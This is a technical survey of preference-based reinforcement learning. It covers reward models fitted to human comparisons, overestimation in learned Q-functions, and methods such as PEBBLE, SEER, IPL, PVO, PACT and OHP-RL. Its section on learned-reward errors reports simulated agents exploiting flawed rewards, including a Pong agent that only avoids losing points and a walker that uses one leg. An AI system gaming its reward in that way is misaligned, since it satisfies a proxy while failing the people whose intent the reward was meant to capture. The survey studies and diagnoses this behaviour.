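# Regularising learned Q-functions in preference-based reinforcement learning: methods, guarantees and failure modes

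## Learning a reward and a value function from human comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a simulated robot or a game-playing program, without a hand-written reward. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. A reward model fitted to those choices then scores everything the agent does, and the agent learns to get a high score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where people can easily recognise good behaviour but would struggle to define it in terms of a robot's sensors.

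The agent has to learn two functions from this small amount of human input. The reward model estimates how good each step is, and the Q-function estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action. Both become inaccurate where data are scarce. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposed SEER, a method that computes a second, cautious set of values from recorded experience and keeps the agent's behaviour close to it. Bai, Zhao and colleagues published a successor, *STAR*, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

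### States, actions and values

At each step the agent observes a state s (for a simulated leg, its joint angles and speeds), takes an action a (the torques on the joints), receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Its policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose actions. The agent aims for a high return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards. Discounting multiplies each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

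A Q-function gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards. The Q-function of the best possible policy, Q-star, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

The optimal value of an action in a given state, called Q-star, is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. An agent that knew Q-star could act optimally by taking the highest-valued action in each state.

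In practice, a neural network called the critic approximates this function. Q-learning trains it by moving its value for (s, a) towards a one-step target, the observed reward plus γ times the critic's own estimate for the best next action. The return that actually followed the action is a less practical target because it is known only after many steps and, for old data, reflects the choices of a policy the agent has since abandoned. With one-step targets, the agent can reuse old experience by storing its transitions in a replay buffer and learning from random batches of them, whichever policy produced them. The drawback is that the reward is the only observed number in each target, and the rest comes from the critic's own estimate.

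With continuous actions such as torques, an algorithm cannot check every action to find the one with the highest Q-value. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the actor, to output an action with a high Q-value under the critic, and use that action in place of the maximising one.

### From comparisons to a learned reward

To turn choices into rewards, Christiano's group borrowed a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model assumes that an unobserved human reward r explains the person's choices. The learned reward r̂ is an estimate of it. For two segments σ⁰ and σ¹, each a short run of states and actions, the predicted probability that the person prefers σ⁰ is

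$$P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_t \hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t) - \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

Suppose r̂ assigns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6 to the three steps of one segment, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 to those of another. The sums are 1.3 and 0.5, the difference is 0.8, and the predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment is about 0.69. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one clear choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that choice. If the person preferred the first segment, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the person preferred the second, the loss is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17, and training pushes the sums much more strongly,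 towards the opposite order. For a tie, the loss gives each outcome half weight.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two segments' summed rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every step leaves the prediction for any two equally long segments unchanged, so the comparisons cannot fix the zero point of r̂, and Christiano's group rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. The loss also keeps falling as the preferred segment's sum exceeds the other's by more, from about 0.018 at a gap of 4 towards zero as the gap goes to infinity. A flexible network trained on a few hundred comparisons can therefore keep widening the gaps on those pairs without learning anything about other behaviour. This is how Bai and colleagues explain the overfitting that STAR's reward loss is meant to limit.

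The model also assumes that people err at random, and most often when two segments are nearly equal. Christiano's group added a 10% chance of a random answer, because human raters make mistakes even on easy pairs. A consistent bias is harder to handle. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark paper, notes that the standard predictor has no information about the kind or degree of a teacher's irrationality, so it can infer poorly what the teacher wants.

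### The learning loop

The 2017 system ran three processes in parallel. In the first, the agent acted and updated its policy to maximise r̂. The second picked pairs of one- to two-second clips from that behaviour and sent them to a person, who could choose one, call them equal or decline to compare them. The third kept refitting r̂ to all the answers so far. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. The human labels covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

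Because r̂ kept changing, Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that train on fresh experience and then throw it away. That costs a great deal of experience. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, found a way to keep the old data, and their loop became the base on which STAR was built:

1. Before any human input, the agent explores. It earns an artificial reward for reaching states far from those already in its buffer, so that the first clips a person sees are varied enough to judge.
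2. The system selects pairs of segments, preferring those about which its reward models are unsure, and a teacher labels them.
3. Training fits r̂ to all the labels collected so far.
4. The new r̂ rescores every transition in the replay buffer.
5. The agent acts, adds transitions to the buffer, and updates critic and actor on random batches from it, until the next round of queries.

The fourth step, relabelling, makes it possible to reuse the data in the buffer. Without it, the buffer would mix rewards from several versions of the reward model, and the critic would learn from all of them at once. In a test on a four-legged walking task, relabelling alone markedly improved performance.

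With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE performed as well on three locomotion tasks as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. The labels came from a scripted teacher, a program that always prefers the segment with the higher true reward, so the result is weak evidence of how PEBBLE would perform with inconsistent human teachers. Lee and colleagues also labelled some tasks themselves. An agent trained on a benchmark's hand-written walking reward had obtained top scores while using only one leg, and 200 human comparisons were enough to train an agent to walk with both.

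All of this describes the online setting, in which the agent keeps acting and can show the teacher its newest behaviour. In the offline setting, the agent must learn a policy from a fixed set of transitions and comparisons, without acting.

### When the learned reward is wrong

A reward model fitted to a few hundred comparisons is used to score millions of steps, most of them unlike anything a person judged. Christiano and colleagues ran experiments in which they collected every label at the start of training. As the agent improved, it moved into situations the labels did not cover, and r̂ captured only part of the true reward. On the video game Pong, some agents did well by the learned reward even though they had learned only to avoid losing points and never to score, which led to very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

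Asking for new comparisons during training gives people a chance to correct such behaviour, and it helped a lot in these experiments. It cannot help an offline agent. For an online agent, the benefit is limited by the label budget, which methods such as PEBBLE and SEER aim to reduce.

### How untried actions acquire inflated values

The critic can be wrong even if r̂ is perfect. Its target needs a value for the action the current policy would take in the next state, and the buffer may hold no example of that action there. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error. Training corrects the critic at recorded state-action pairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that no loss constrains the network at unrecorded pairs, so it can assign them any values that make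 the recorded pairs look consistent.

Such errors may be positive or negative, but taking the maximum over estimated values biases the target upwards. Suppose three actions are each truly worth 5, and the critic's error on each is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each estimate is unbiased, but the largest is 6 unless all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. The expected maximum is therefore 5.75, which is 0.75 too high. An actor trained to choose actions with high critic values also comes to favour overestimated actions, but more gradually.

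The error then spreads to earlier states. Overestimating one state's value by 10 adds 9.9 to the target of the state before it and about 9 to the value of a state ten steps earlier, if the policy leads to the overestimated state. Training the actor on these values makes it more likely to choose the overrated action, which brings the bad estimate into more targets.

An agent that can act corrects an overestimated value by trying the action and learning from the result. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup note that overestimation may even help such an agent by leading it to explore unfamiliar states. An offline agent cannot make this correction. To test the effect of not acting, they trained two agents on the same growing dataset from a simulated hopping robot, but let only one of them act. The other agent performed far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. Training offline on a large,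 deliberately varied dataset from a million steps of exploration did not solve the problem either.

In preference-based learning, even online interaction only partly corrects errors in the Q-function. Trying an action shows the agent where it leads, but the action's reward is still predicted by r̂, and that prediction isn't checked against human judgement until someone compares a relevant segment.

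### What a second critic can and cannot fix

The standard defence comes from Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics from different random starting points and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target. SEER and STAR both build on it for continuous actions, with r̂ in place of the environment's reward:

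$$y = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{j=1,2} Q_{\bar\theta_j}(s',a')$$

Here a′ is the actor's choice in the next state plus a little noise, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the critics, which keep the target from shifting at every update. If one critic overestimates an action's value by chance, the other probably does not, and taking the minimum discards the overestimate. The minimum can also underestimate values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual reason for accepting this: underestimation may slow improvement, but overestimation drives the actor towards actions that only appear valuable.

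Taking the minimum of two value estimates, as TD3 does, improves returns on most tasks. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed this step and kept everything else, average return fell from 4,185 to 850 on a four-legged robot called Ant and from 3,305 to 1,837 on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) also finds that TD3 underestimates values on HalfCheetah and that less pessimistic settings give higher returns there. The right amount of pessimism therefore depends on the task and isn't known in advance.

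How much the minimum removes depends on how differently the two critics err. *Hybrid TD3* (2026) works out the case in which both errors are Gaussian and independent, with mean μ and spread σ. The bias of the minimum is then

$$\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx \mu - 0.56\,\sigma$$

where π is the number 3.14. With μ = 0 the result is an underestimate. With μ = 2 and σ = 1, an overestimate of about 1.44 survives. Independence is also the favourable case. If the two errors have correlation ρ, the reduction shrinks to σ√((1−ρ)/π), which at ρ = 0.9 is only about 0.18σ. Real critics do share errors, because they learn from the same buffer towards the same target, and the TD3 paper itself concedes that they are "not entirely independent". For an action that appears nowhere in the buffer, neither critic has any evidence with which to contradict the other.

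In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) measured how much error remains with paired critics. They trained a TD3 agent on a simulated walking dog, then reset the simulator to states held out from training. In each state, they let the current policy choose an action and compared the critic's value with the real next step. The critics were less accurate on these actions than on held-out recorded ones, and overestimation grew when the agent made 8 or 16 updates per new observation instead of one. This matters here because PEBBLE and its successors gain efficiency by learning more from old data.

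Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) ran a harsher test in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, giving an agent 1,000 random transitions and then up to 100,000 updates with no new data. The estimated values diverged even for actions in the buffer, although the agent used the minimum of two critics. They suspect that overestimated values for untried actions start the divergence and that the optimiser's momentum then amplifies it. Penalising the actor for deviating from recorded actions greatly reduced the divergence but did not stop it, and keeping the penalty on throughout training impaired exploration.

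SEER and STAR also hold the policy near a reference, and they measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two policies π and π̂ over a finite set of actions in the same state it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on actions that are unlikely under π̂. It is infinite if π gives positive probability to an action that has zero probability under π̂. Swapping the two policies can change its value. For example, if π gives two actions probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 while π̂ gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37, and with the roles reversed it is about 0.51.

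A second critic does not protect against a wrong reward model, because both critics' targets use the same r̂. If r̂ overrates every step of some endless behaviour by 0.1, then with γ = 0.99 two perfectly trained critics will both overrate that behaviour by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so taking the lower estimate does not reduce the error. The critics' loss uses r̂ in place of the human reward r, so a critic can satisfy the Bellman equation for r̂ exactly and still rank actions in an order the person would reject.

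## What it means for a value function to agree with human preferences

Researchers have meant at least three things when they say that a critic agrees with human preferences. Its values may come from a reward that fits the person's comparisons. The values may themselves imply a reward that fits those comparisons, which makes a separate reward model unnecessary. Or they may rank an action that a person chose above the action the agent proposed in the same state. A critic can have one of these properties without the others.

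A task with a real robot helps to distinguish them. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm to press a bell. Its human supervisors wanted the arm to come down from above. Without their guidance, the learned policy prioritised fast contact and often moved sideways close to the bell, which can tip it over. Suppose a person watches a clip of each route and prefers the cautious one from above, but a learned reward r̂ totals 2 over the cautious clip and 3 over the sideways clip. (The totals are invented, since the real robot received only a reward for success.) The Bradley-Terry model then gives the person's choice a probability of only 0.27.

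### Values computed from a fitted reward

In PEBBLE, SEER and STAR, the critic can agree with the person's preferences only as far as r̂ does. In the bell example, a perfectly trained critic will give the sideways route a higher value unless the rewards after the clips make up the difference. If the labels include this comparison, training on its loss of 1.31 pushes r̂ up for the cautious route relative to the sideways one. If nobody compared the two routes, the critic's training will not reveal the mistake, although methods that are pessimistic about the reward can lower r̂ where labels are scarce.

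Even a reward model that predicts every label correctly can assign different rewards to individual steps, because a label constrains only the difference between two segments' summed rewards. Rewards of 2 then 0 over a two-step segment fit the same labels as rewards of 0 then 2. But the value a critic learns for the second step includes an immediate reward of 0 in the first case and 2 in the second.

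Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, compared fitted rewards with true rewards on two simulated walker tasks. The fitted rewards bunched towards the middle of the range and missed much of the structure of the true ones. Policies derived from the fitted rewards also obtained much lower returns than policies that the same procedure derived from the true rewards, so the error was more than a uniform compression of the scale, which would have been harmless.

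### Values that imply a reward

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, remove the reward model. For a fixed policy, let V(s′) be the value of arriving in state s′, averaged over the actions the policy would take there. The Bellman equation for that policy is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

and rearranging it gives the reward that the critic's values imply:

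$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

If Q(s, a) is 10, the next state is worth 9.6 and γ is 0.99, the implied reward is 10 − 9.504, or about 0.5. As long as the policy stays fixed, every reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function and every Q-function to one reward function, so learning both is redundant. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) puts the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula where r̂ would normally go, and trains the critic on the comparisons directly. With σ⁺ for the preferred segment and σ⁻ for the other, the loss is

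$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_{\sigma^+} r_Q - \sum_{\sigma^-} r_Q\Big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_Q(s,a)^2\big]$$

The second term, a penalty on the square of the implied reward, is essential. Comparisons of equally long segments cannot determine the zero point of the reward, but the critic's values depend on it. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, an extra reward of 1 per step raises every Q-value by 100. Hejna and Sadigh point out that many algorithms gradually raise Q until it reaches its maximum. If the implied reward can drift upwards without penalty, the maximum keeps rising and the algorithm may never reach it.

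The penalty grows as rewards get larger in either direction, so it stops this drift and keeps the implied rewards of a few labelled pairs from moving apart without limit. With a finite table of states and actions, the penalised problem is ordinary regularised logistic regression, which has a single minimum. Hejna and Sadigh use this uniqueness to prove that IPL converges to the best policy for the penalised, preference-fitting reward, provided the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm converges. Setting λ to zero cut the normalised score from 73.6 to 10.4 on a simulated hopper dataset and from 57.6 to 13.8 on a task where a robot arm moves a can.

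Keeping rewards near zero is a convention, though, and the person never expressed a preference for it. The convention is harmless in an endless task, because adding a constant to every reward changes the value of all actions equally. It matters when an episode ends at success and routes differ in length. If the cautious approach to the bell takes 30 steps and the sideways approach takes 10, adding 0.1 to every step's reward raises the cautious route's return by 2 more than the sideways route's, before discounting. A separate reward model rescaled to a mean of zero has the same problem.

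The derivation also works for any fixed policy, including a bad one, so IPL has to alternate between fitting Q to the comparisons and improving the V in the formula. For their main experiments, Hejna and Sadigh took V from implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm that, like SEER's conservative estimate, uses only recorded actions. They used human comparisons on eight datasets and ran the same algorithm with a separate reward model as a control.

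Hejna and Sadigh report that IPL does as well or better on six of the eight datasets, but they count small deficits as ties. In their table, the separate reward model scores higher on six datasets, four times by less than 3 points, and averages about 84 against IPL's 79. Most of that gap comes from one hopper dataset, where it scored 103.0 and IPL scored 74.5. IPL varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2, and used about 20% fewer parameters. Dropping the reward model therefore does little harm to scores on most of these tasks, but there is no sign that it makes the agent follow people's preferences more closely. Hejna and Sadigh also note that the implied reward changes whenever the policy does, which can make training less stable than with a fixed r̂.

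In the bell example, IPL has no separate r̂ that could conflict with the critic. A comparison favouring the route from above changes the critic's values until the implied rewards fit the comparison or the penalty outweighs the improvement in fit. If that comparison is missing, the implied rewards can favour the sideways route, just as r̂ did. Even if the implied rewards fit the comparison, Q may favour moving sideways, because Q also includes rewards that come after the clip.

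### Matching differences between whole segments

*Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization* (Kang and Oh, 2026) keeps the reward model but changes what the critic has to match. It starts from the statistical guarantee available for a reward r̂ fitted to comparisons, which limits the error in r̂'s *difference* between two trajectories but not the error at any single step. Ordinary critic training nevertheless forces the critic to match r̂ step by step, and each step's error then spreads to earlier states.

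Their method, PVO, starts by fitting r̂ as usual. It then computes the critic's implied reward, as IPL does, and sums it over each of two segments. The value alignment loss asks only that the two implied sums differ by as much as r̂'s sums do:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VA}} = \sum_{\text{pairs}}\Big[\Big(\sum_{\sigma^0} r_Q - \sum_{\sigma^1} r_Q\Big) - \Big(\sum_{\sigma^0} \hat r - \sum_{\sigma^1} \hat r\Big)\Big]^2$$

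If r̂ totals 3 and 2 over the segments and the implied rewards total 5 and 4, the loss is zero because both pairs of totals differ by 1. r̂ scores both segments, so the pairs need no human labels and PVO can use the whole offline dataset. Unlike IPL, PVO has no penalty to fix the level of the reward. In Kang and Oh's theory, every episode has the same length, so adding a constant to every reward cannot change which action looks best.

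They prove that, with high probability, PVO finds a policy within ε of the best possible return from a number of labelled comparisons M that grows as

$$M = O\!\left(\frac{C^2\,\kappa^2\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Halving ε quadruples the number of labels and unlabelled pairs required. The factor κ is large when some comparisons are nearly certain, since an answer that everyone would give carries little information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if trajectory rewards can differ by up to 5, κ is about 150.

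C measures coverage and involves the theorem's strongest assumption. It bounds how much an error in the implied reward can grow when trajectories come from a new policy instead of from the data, and the bound must hold for every policy that acts greedily on some candidate value function. If one of those policies reaches regions that the data don't cover, C may be unbounded, and the theorem then gives no guarantee. The theorem also requires that the candidate functions include the true reward, the true dynamics and the value function of every policy.

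Two earlier algorithms, APPO and FREEHAND, need data that cover only one good policy, but each has a drawback. The number of unlabelled trajectories APPO needs grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies it by 16. FREEHAND matches the 1/ε² rate but requires a search that no computer can carry out at a useful scale. PVO's practical version departs from its theorem by using the next state recorded in the data instead of a learned model of the dynamics.

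Kang and Oh tested PVO on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, using a program to label 25-step segments by their true return. PVO had the highest average success rate on both collections of datasets. Replacing the usual critic loss with the value alignment loss also improved two other offline algorithms. Kang and Oh hypothesise that spreading the reward model's errors over a whole segment limits the damage, which fits the results. Spreading the errors would not help in the bell example, because PVO would train the critic to reproduce the mistaken margin of 1 in favour of the sideways route.

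### Ranking a person's action above the agent's

In human-in-the-loop robotics, a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. Each takeover provides a comparison without a separate labelling session, because it shows that the person preferred their own action in that state to the one the policy proposed. The critic agrees with this preference if Q(s, person's action) > Q(s, policy's action). These robots usually receive a reward of 1 for success, so the comparisons correct the critic's values and the policy without first learning a reward model r̂.

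HIL-SERL, a widely used system of this kind, stores the person's corrections in the replay buffer and trains on them like any other data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that this gives credit to the wrong steps. Suppose the robot drifts off course, a person rescues it, and the task succeeds. The Bellman target passes the reward for success back through the whole episode, including the drift that made the rescue necessary. Their method, PACT, changes the training in four steps:

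1. A progress model, trained on 20 demonstrations, estimates from camera images and the arm's position how much of the task is complete. A drop of more than 0.045 within four steps marks the start of a suspect segment. The segment ends when progress rises for three steps running, or just before the takeover.
2. At the takeover, PACT subtracts the critic's value for the person's action from its value for the policy's action. If the result is negative, the critic already ranks the two correctly and PACT makes no correction.
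3. If the result is positive, PACT subtracts it from the Bellman targets of the suspect segment, with a weight that grows from about 0.05 at the start to 1 at the end.
4. A separate loss moves the actor towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

If the critic assigns 0.8 to the policy's action and 0.6 to the person's, the correction is 0.2 for the last suspect step and about 0.01 for the first. The correction lowers the values of steps before the takeover but does not directly change either of the two values whose order was wrong. PACT therefore treats the wrong ranking as a sign that the earlier steps are suspect, without requiring the critic to rank the two actions correctly.

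On five tasks with a real robot arm, PACT raised the average success rate from 58.0% to 82.5%. The share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%, and average training time fell from 81 to 63 minutes. Liu and colleagues also measured the critics' bias on the suspect segments by subtracting the discounted return the episode produced from the critic's value.

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT | Critic bias, HIL-SERL | Critic bias, PACT |
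|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 85.0% | 95.0% | +0.029 | −0.042 |
| Insertion | 73.0% | 90.0% | +0.114 | −0.061 |
| Pick | 67.0% | 95.0% | +0.019 | −0.107 |
| Pick and place | 55.0% | 70.0% | +0.054 | −0.146 |
| Assembly | 10.0% | 62.5% | +0.060 | −0.152 |

PACT replaced overestimation with underestimation, and its bias was larger in magnitude on four of the five tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its training as unbiased, but the measure of bias is itself doubtful. All the measured episodes succeeded with a person's help, so their returns are probably higher than the policy would have earned alone, and even a critic that accurately valued the unaided policy would appear to underestimate. The measurements therefore show that PACT lowers values, but not which critic is more accurate. In a test on the insertion task, removing the correction to the critic cut success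 after 30 minutes from 90% to 60%, and removing the actor's loss cut it to 80%. Lowering the values evidently helped on that task, whether or not it made them more accurate.

OHP-RL responds in the opposite way when the critic's ranking contradicts the person's. It adds a term to the actor's loss that pulls the policy towards the person's action, and multiplies that term by a gate between 0 and 1. In states where a person took over, training moves the gate towards

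$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(Q(s, a_{\text{person}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{policy}})\big)$$

and in states the robot handled alone, it moves the gate towards zero. With the values above, 0.6 for the person's action and 0.8 for the policy's, the target is 0.45. If the values were reversed it would be 0.55. PACT thus treats the disagreement as evidence against the critic, and OHP-RL treats it as a reason to follow the person slightly less. The difference is small in practice, because values in a task with a single success reward of 1 lie roughly between 0 and 1, and the target then stays between about 0.27 and 0.73.

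Working without help, the policies trained with OHP-RL succeeded in 100% of trials at pressing the bell, 70% at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag, compared with 98%, 36% and 16% for HIL-SERL. Mo and colleagues also replaced the gate's target with a constant 0.5 in the takeover states. The arm still pressed the bell every time, but took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. Fixing the gate at 0.5 in all states reduced success to 76%. In bell pressing, fading out the guidance where the robot had managed alone therefore seems to have mattered more for success than the critic's estimate of the value of the person's action.

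The success rate on the bell task is also a poor measure of agreement with the person. HIL-SERL and OHP-RL differ by only two points because the success reward does not depend on how the arm reached the bell. The learned gate was highest close to the bell, where a sideways approach is most likely to fail, so the people's preference for approaching from above affected the policy most there.

A takeover gives information about only one state. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) extends that information to the states the agent was about to enter. Before the agent acts, a simple model predicts where it will be over the next ten steps if it keeps repeating its proposed action, and a screen displays the path. If the person intervenes, the method records a preference for the person's action over the agent's in the current state and in each of the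 next L predicted states. It trains the policy directly on these preference pairs and also trains it to imitate the person, without a critic or a task reward.

The person would not necessarily choose the same correction four steps later, so a larger L buys coverage with less reliable labels. Cai and colleagues prove that the agent's return falls short of the person's by at most the order of

$$\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}$$

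where ε is the remaining training error, δ_pref the error in the copied labels and δ_dist the mismatch between the states in the preference data and those the agent visits. Raising L increases δ_pref and reduces δ_dist. In a driving simulator, L = 4 worked best.

With a real person supervising 10,000 steps, the method reached a success rate of 76% on new roads, compared with 46% for PVP, which instead encodes the person's choices in a value function. The person controlled 29% of the steps, against 49% with PVP. When a neural network replaced the person, the agent trained on the preference pairs alone succeeded only 4% of the time, so it also needed the imitation loss to learn to drive. The theory and the method both assume that the person's correction is right, and all the experiments took place in simulation.

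### If people compare regret

All of this except the takeover methods assumes that people compare the reward earned within each clip. A rival view is that they judge how far each clip falls short of the best the agent could have done. Consider a task with reward only at the goal. If two clips both end before the goal, their rewards both sum to zero, so the summed-reward model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. Yet a person can easily see which agent is heading the right way. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, add that people may prefer a decision that earned less if it would have turned out well in most plausible circumstances. They support this with constructed examples and earlier psychology research, but did not directly test how people answer such comparisons.

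The simplest version of this view scores each step by its optimal advantage, the amount by which the action's value exceeds the value of the state under the best policy:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Leaving aside the small rewards for randomness that some formulations include, the best action scores zero and every other action scores less. If transitions are predictable and γ is close to 1, the advantages over a segment add up to

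$$\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t) \approx \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

This can remove the conflict in the bell example. Suppose both clips start in a state worth 6. The cautious clip earns 2 and ends above the bell in a state worth 4, so its advantages sum to 0. The sideways clip earns 3 but ends in a state worth only 1, because the bell may tip, so its advantages sum to −2. The model now predicts that the person chooses the cautious clip with probability 0.88. The rewards of 2 and 3 were already correct, and a critic trained on them would also favour the cautious route, since 2 + 4 exceeds 3 + 1. Changing r̂ until the cautious clip had the higher sum of rewards would therefore be a mistake.

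If the reward model learns the advantage exactly, a critic trained on the corrected r̂ can still rank the actions correctly. The best action earns zero in every state, so the optimal critic reproduces the advantages. The level of the reward again matters, however. If r̂ equals the advantage plus 0.1, an agent whose episode ends at success can earn more by delaying success, provided that each delaying action has an advantage above −0.1. There is also little reason to train a critic on such a score, because it already takes the future into account. Bellman updates would add no information and would again risk inflating the values of untried actions.

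Contrastive Preference Learning, which Joey Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops both the critic and the reward model. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method gives the policy a small reward for randomness, weighted by α. The optimal advantage then equals α log π*(a|s), so the policy's own log-probabilities can serve as the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. Untried actions remain a problem, because training can lower the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected actions by the same amount without changing the loss, and the lost probability then goes to actions that appear in neither segment. Hejna's group reduced the problem by giving the rejected segment less weight.

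Cho and colleagues object that the optimal advantage treats every segment as if the best policy had produced it. Their alternative, negative regret, is Q^π(s, a) − V*(s), where π is the policy that produced the segment. Under this score, an early, clumsy policy gets less credit for starting down the cautious route, because it would probably have knocked the bell over later. The distinction matters for a replay buffer, which mixes segments from many policies. Using the score requires knowing or guessing which policy produced each segment, and guessing worked noticeably worse when the data came from several policies of different quality. The score is also an odd description of how people judge segments, because they see a short clip and not the policy that produced it.

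In simulated robot-arm tasks, the regret score beat Contrastive Preference Learning in 22 of 24 combinations of task and dataset. It beat all three comparison methods in 14 of the 24. In nine of the other ten, the best method was one that fits a reward to the comparisons and then trains a critic on that reward.

These experiments cannot show whether people judge by regret, because Cho and colleagues labelled the segments with a program that compared *estimated regret*. Kang and Oh's program compared true returns, which is what PVO assumes. Hejna and Sadigh's experiments with human comparisons don't answer the question either, because the methods they compared all score a segment by its rewards.

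## Estimating values from recorded experience and using them to restrain the policy

SEER and STAR keep the assumption that people compare summed rewards. They also keep PEBBLE's training loop, in which a main critic Qθ learns from r̂, and add the conservative estimate Q̂. Q̂ is computed from the same buffer and r̂, but its estimates of future rewards use only actions in the buffer. A penalty discourages the agent from following the main critic where the two estimates disagree.

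A task with two states shows the calculation. In state s0, action L ends the episode with a learned reward of 0.4, and action M earns nothing but leads to state s1. In s1, action u ends the episode with a reward of 0.5. The agent has never tried the other action there, v, and the main critic's network happens to assign it 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the two estimates for M are

$$Q_\theta(s_0,M) = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81, \qquad \hat Q(s_0,M) = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$$

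Both estimates value L at 0.4, its reward. They differ by 0.36 on M only because of a guess about v, which may be right.

### The replay buffer as a graph

When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, as in a puzzle game, SEER stores its experience as a directed graph. Each state is a point, and each recorded transition is an arrow from one state to the next. Bai and colleagues maintain the graph as follows:

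1. A new transition from s to s′ through action a adds an arrow carrying the learned reward r̂(s, a), a count N(s, a, s′) of 1 and a value Q̂(s, a) of 0. If the same transition happens again, its count goes up by one.
2. Each state keeps a list of the actions the agent has tried there, written ∂A(s).
3. The counts give estimated transition probabilities. If action a in state s led to one state three times and to another once, the estimates are 0.75 and 0.25.
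4. Value iteration, the repeated application of a Bellman equation, updates Q̂ on a batch of states.
5. When training changes r̂, the new rewards replace the old ones on every arrow.

The update in the fourth step is

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \sum_{s'} \hat p(s'\mid s,a)\Big[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in \partial A(s')} \hat Q(s',a')\Big], \qquad \hat p(s'\mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s''} N(s,a,s'')}$$

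It is the Bellman optimality equation with estimated probabilities in place of the true ones and the maximum taken over tried actions instead of all actions. In s1 only u has been tried, so the 0.9 for v cannot enter the calculation.

The order of the updates affects how quickly values spread. If reward arrives only at the end of a 100-step route, updating the states from first to last moves the information back one step per pass, whereas updating them from last to first carries it to the start in a single pass, so SEER samples states in reverse order. A hash table finds any state or transition in constant time, so each step needs little extra computation, although Bai and colleagues warn in STAR that relabelling becomes computationally demanding as the number of stored transitions grows.

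The hash table also counts two visits as the same state only if their observations match exactly. A box-pushing puzzle on a small grid can return to the same position many times, but a simulated runner almost never does because its joint angles are real numbers. The continuous version of the method therefore needs a different estimate.

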